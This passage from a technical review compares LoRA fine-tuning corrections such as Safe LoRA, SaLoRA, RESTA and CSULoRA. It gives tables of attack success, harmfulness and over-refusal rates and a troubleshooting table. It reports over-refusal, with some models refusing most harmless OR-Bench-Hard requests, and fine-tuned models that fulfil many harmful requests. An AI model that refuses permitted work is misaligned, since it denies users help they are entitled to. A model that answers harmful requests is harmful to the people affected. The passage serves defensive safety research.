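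| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
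| Tasks and distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |

Training on the safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers from Mistral, but the model then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. These refusals didn't show up in the task scores. Mistral scored 53.2 out of 100 on code completion with the safety examples and 54.1 without them, a small difference because requests to complete code don't look harmful.

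Distillation kept each model's behavior close to the original. Llama kept its refusals but also its excess caution, and Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. A method that only preserves the original model's behavior doesn't suit a developer who is unhappy with that behavior.

Including more harmless requests among the safety examples can reduce over-refusal. When half of the 500 examples were harmless requests, instead of 30%, Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 11 to 15 points lower, but its attack success rate was 1 to 6 points higher. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this with only two task orders, so the best ratio could differ for another model.

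### Repeating the runs

The random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples, can change the result by several percentage points. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A developer who ran a safety method once and ordinary LoRA once could see a gap of nine percentage points even if the method had no effect.

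Part of that range came from sampling. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks its most likely next token, but at 0.7 it sometimes picks others, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The fine-tuned models generally varied more between repeated tests than the original models. The test should use the same temperature as the product.

The order of the training tasks can affect the ASR more than the seed does. In the tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the standard deviation of the ASR across three seeds was at most 2.5 points. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible orders of the same three tasks. A developer who trains on several tasks in a row should test the order they will use.

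Fraser and colleagues also ran a control that can help find the cause of a loss. They replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with answers from the original Llama model, then trained the same model on them. Harmfulness rose much less than with the datasets' own answers. In their tests, then, most of the damage came from the new content or style of the data, and little came from the mechanics of LoRA training.

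### What Safe LoRA cost in other tests

Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to their fine-tuned checkpoints. For each model and dataset, they report the most accurate LoRA checkpoint and both the safest and the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoints. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then harmfulness rate.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
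|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.94%, 5.11% | 68.46%, 6.93% | 49.73%, 2.50% | 67.78%, 3.18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.07%, 5.11% | 74.07%, 3.62% | 67.73%, 3.29% | 69.93%, 6.72% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Science10k | 26.13%, 9.39% | 55.40%, 10.76% | 46.33%, 5.98% | 47.40%, 8.27% |
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 57.70%, 27.01% | 72.78%, 8.46% | 78.09%, 6.59% | 79.08%, 6.94% |
| Qwen-3-4B, ARC | 78.15%, 27.01% | 86.89%, 48.74% | 84.83%, 4.48% | 85.86%, 5.75% |
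| Qwen-3-8B, Science10k | 23.73%, 6.80% | 77.73%, 5.71% | 67.80%, 6.57% | 75.93%, 9.74% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the accuracy lost with Safe LoRA depended almost entirely on the choice of checkpoint. The most accurate checkpoint lost less than one point and was less than half as harmful as LoRA. The safest checkpoint kept only about a sixth of LoRA's accuracy gain. It was 18 points less accurate than the most accurate checkpoint and produced about 13 fewer harmful responses out of 1,840.

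On Science10k, Safe LoRA was costly for both Llama models. The 1-billion-parameter model lost at least 8 points of accuracy, whichever checkpoint they chose.

Qwen-3-4B improved on both measures with GSM8K. Moving back toward the original model can't explain this, because the original was less accurate and much more harmful. LoRA may have changed the weights too much, in which case a smaller update could improve both maths accuracy and safety. The large drop in harmfulness on ARC probably has a different cause. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA reduced the incoherence from training on one-letter answers, so the classifier had fewer fragments to misclassify.

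Qwen-3-8B got worse on both measures with Science10k. Ordinary LoRA had made this model slightly safer than the original, so undoing part of the update could make it more harmful again. That would explain the safest checkpoint's rate of 6.57%. But the most accurate checkpoint's rate of 9.74% is higher than both the original and LoRA rates, so the correction or the choice of checkpoint must have had some other effect.

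The comparison slightly favors Safe LoRA on safety because Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked for the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint but chose the LoRA checkpoint only by accuracy. Another LoRA checkpoint may have been nearly as safe as the Safe LoRA one. A fairer test would compare each method's safest checkpoint among those that reach the same accuracy.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Safe LoRA on their Llama-3-8B-Instruct models with a threshold of 0.5. It lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 38.3% to 20.3%, but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Before fine-tuning, these rates were 5.8% and 72.4%, so Safe LoRA reversed slightly more than half of the change on both measures. We would expect this if Safe LoRA mainly undoes part of the fine-tuning, which would restore unwanted refusals along with useful ones.

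At the same threshold, Safe LoRA did not improve safety for Mistral. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not tune the threshold for each model. They measured the increase in over-refusal after the correction but not task accuracy, so their test does not show how much of its learned skill the adapter lost.

In an outside test, SaLoRA, which restricts the adapter during training, gave only limited protection when some of the training data was harmful. When Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless data, its refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% with ordinary LoRA and to 99% with SaLoRA, so SaLoRA had little to repair. When 5% of the data was harmful, LoRA gave attack success rates of 94% to 96% on a Llama and a Qwen model, and SaLoRA lowered them only to 84% and 88%.

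### Seven methods on two models

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the methods covered here. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it on instruction-following data with 5% unsafe examples. The instruction score below is the average on IFEval, and ASR is the share of AdvBench prompts that received no recognized refusal.

| Method | Instructions, Llama | ASR, Llama | Instructions, Gemma | ASR, Gemma |
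|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.57% | 2.69% | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| LoRA | 82.96% | 60.58% | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89% | 62.12% | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| SPLoRA | 81.21% | 52.31% | 86.77% | 50.19% |
| SaLoRA | 81.59% | 40.58% | 85.00% | 54.62% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.77% | 71.54% | 84.39% | 49.23% |
| RESTA | 66.47% | 5.19% | 63.57% | 6.54% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% | 85.78% | 1.35% |

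RESTA tries to restore safety by adding a fixed set of weight changes, called a "safety vector", to the fine-tuned model. It brought back most refusals, but both models then followed instructions worse than before fine-tuning. Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the test of general knowledge, also fell from 77.13% to 68.26%. The other methods kept that score within about 1.4 points of the original on both models, so their main losses were in task performance and safety.

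Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but did not work on Llama, where instruction-following fell by 2.07 points and the attack success rate rose slightly. CSULoRA, which shrinks the suspicious parts of an update instead of deleting them, was the only method that restored refusals on both models and kept a clear gain on the task. Its score was 3.76 points lower than LoRA's on Llama and rose by 1.36 points on Gemma.

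The paper also combines the two measures by multiplying the instruction score by 1 − ASR. On Llama, the original model scores 71.59, higher than every method except CSULoRA, which scores 77.83. By this measure, a developer with such data would have done better not to fine-tune than to use any of the other six methods. But the formula gives the same penalty for a 10% loss of instruction-following as for a rise in ASR from 0% to 10%, and few developers would consider these equally bad when the harms are serious.

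CSULoRA's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, partly because its developers ran the comparison themselves and used only one random seed. Seed variation is unlikely to produce gaps of 40 or 50 points, but it could account for SPLoRA's 8-point improvement over LoRA on Llama.

The competing methods also ran with default or recommended settings. A threshold above 0.5 would have made Safe LoRA replace more of the Llama updates, which might have restored the refusals but reduced task performance further. The table therefore doesn't show how CSULoRA compares with a well-tuned competitor.

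The judge checked responses against a list of refusal phrases, so it could miss harmful instructions that follow a refusal and count incoherent text as a successful attack. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that it can't assess how harmful a response is. Running a content classifier on the same responses would be an easy way to check the ranking.

Finally, the comparison covers only training data contaminated with unsafe examples. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added these examples because training on harmless data had damaged safety inconsistently in their early experiments. A developer with clean data might lose few refusals with ordinary LoRA, and would then accept the drawbacks of a correction for little benefit.

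### Diagnosing a bad result

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness jumps and many responses are one word | The model applies the task's answer format to everything | Label incoherent responses separately, then rewrite the harmful prompts in the task's format |
| ASR rises but harmfulness doesn't | The model answers safely without refusing, or the judge misses new refusal wording | Read the responses that the two judges disagree on |
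| ASR is low but harmfulness is high | The model refuses and then helps, or adds a warning to a harmful answer | Judge the whole response instead of looking for phrases |
| One set of harmful prompts improves and another gets worse | The change is small, or it differs by type of harm | Compare categories, and count the prompts whose outcome changed |
| Task accuracy holds but harmless requests get refused | Too many refusals in the training data, or a correction that restored the original model's caution | Compare with the original on two over-refusal tests, then add harmless examples |
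| Refusals return but task accuracy falls to near its original level | The correction removed most of the adapter | Compare the size of the update before and after, and try a milder correction |
| A correction has no effect on refusals | The threshold selects too few updates, or the wrong ones | Count the replaced updates, then tune the threshold on separate prompts |
| A general test falls below the level of guessing | Refusals or badly formatted answers | Read the answers and score them by hand |
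| Harmless training removes many refusals | Unfamiliar content or style, or a high learning rate | Train on the model's own answers to the same questions, and separately at a lower learning rate |
| A method's advantage disappears in a second run | Variation between seeds or between sampled responses | Train with at least three seeds and report the range |
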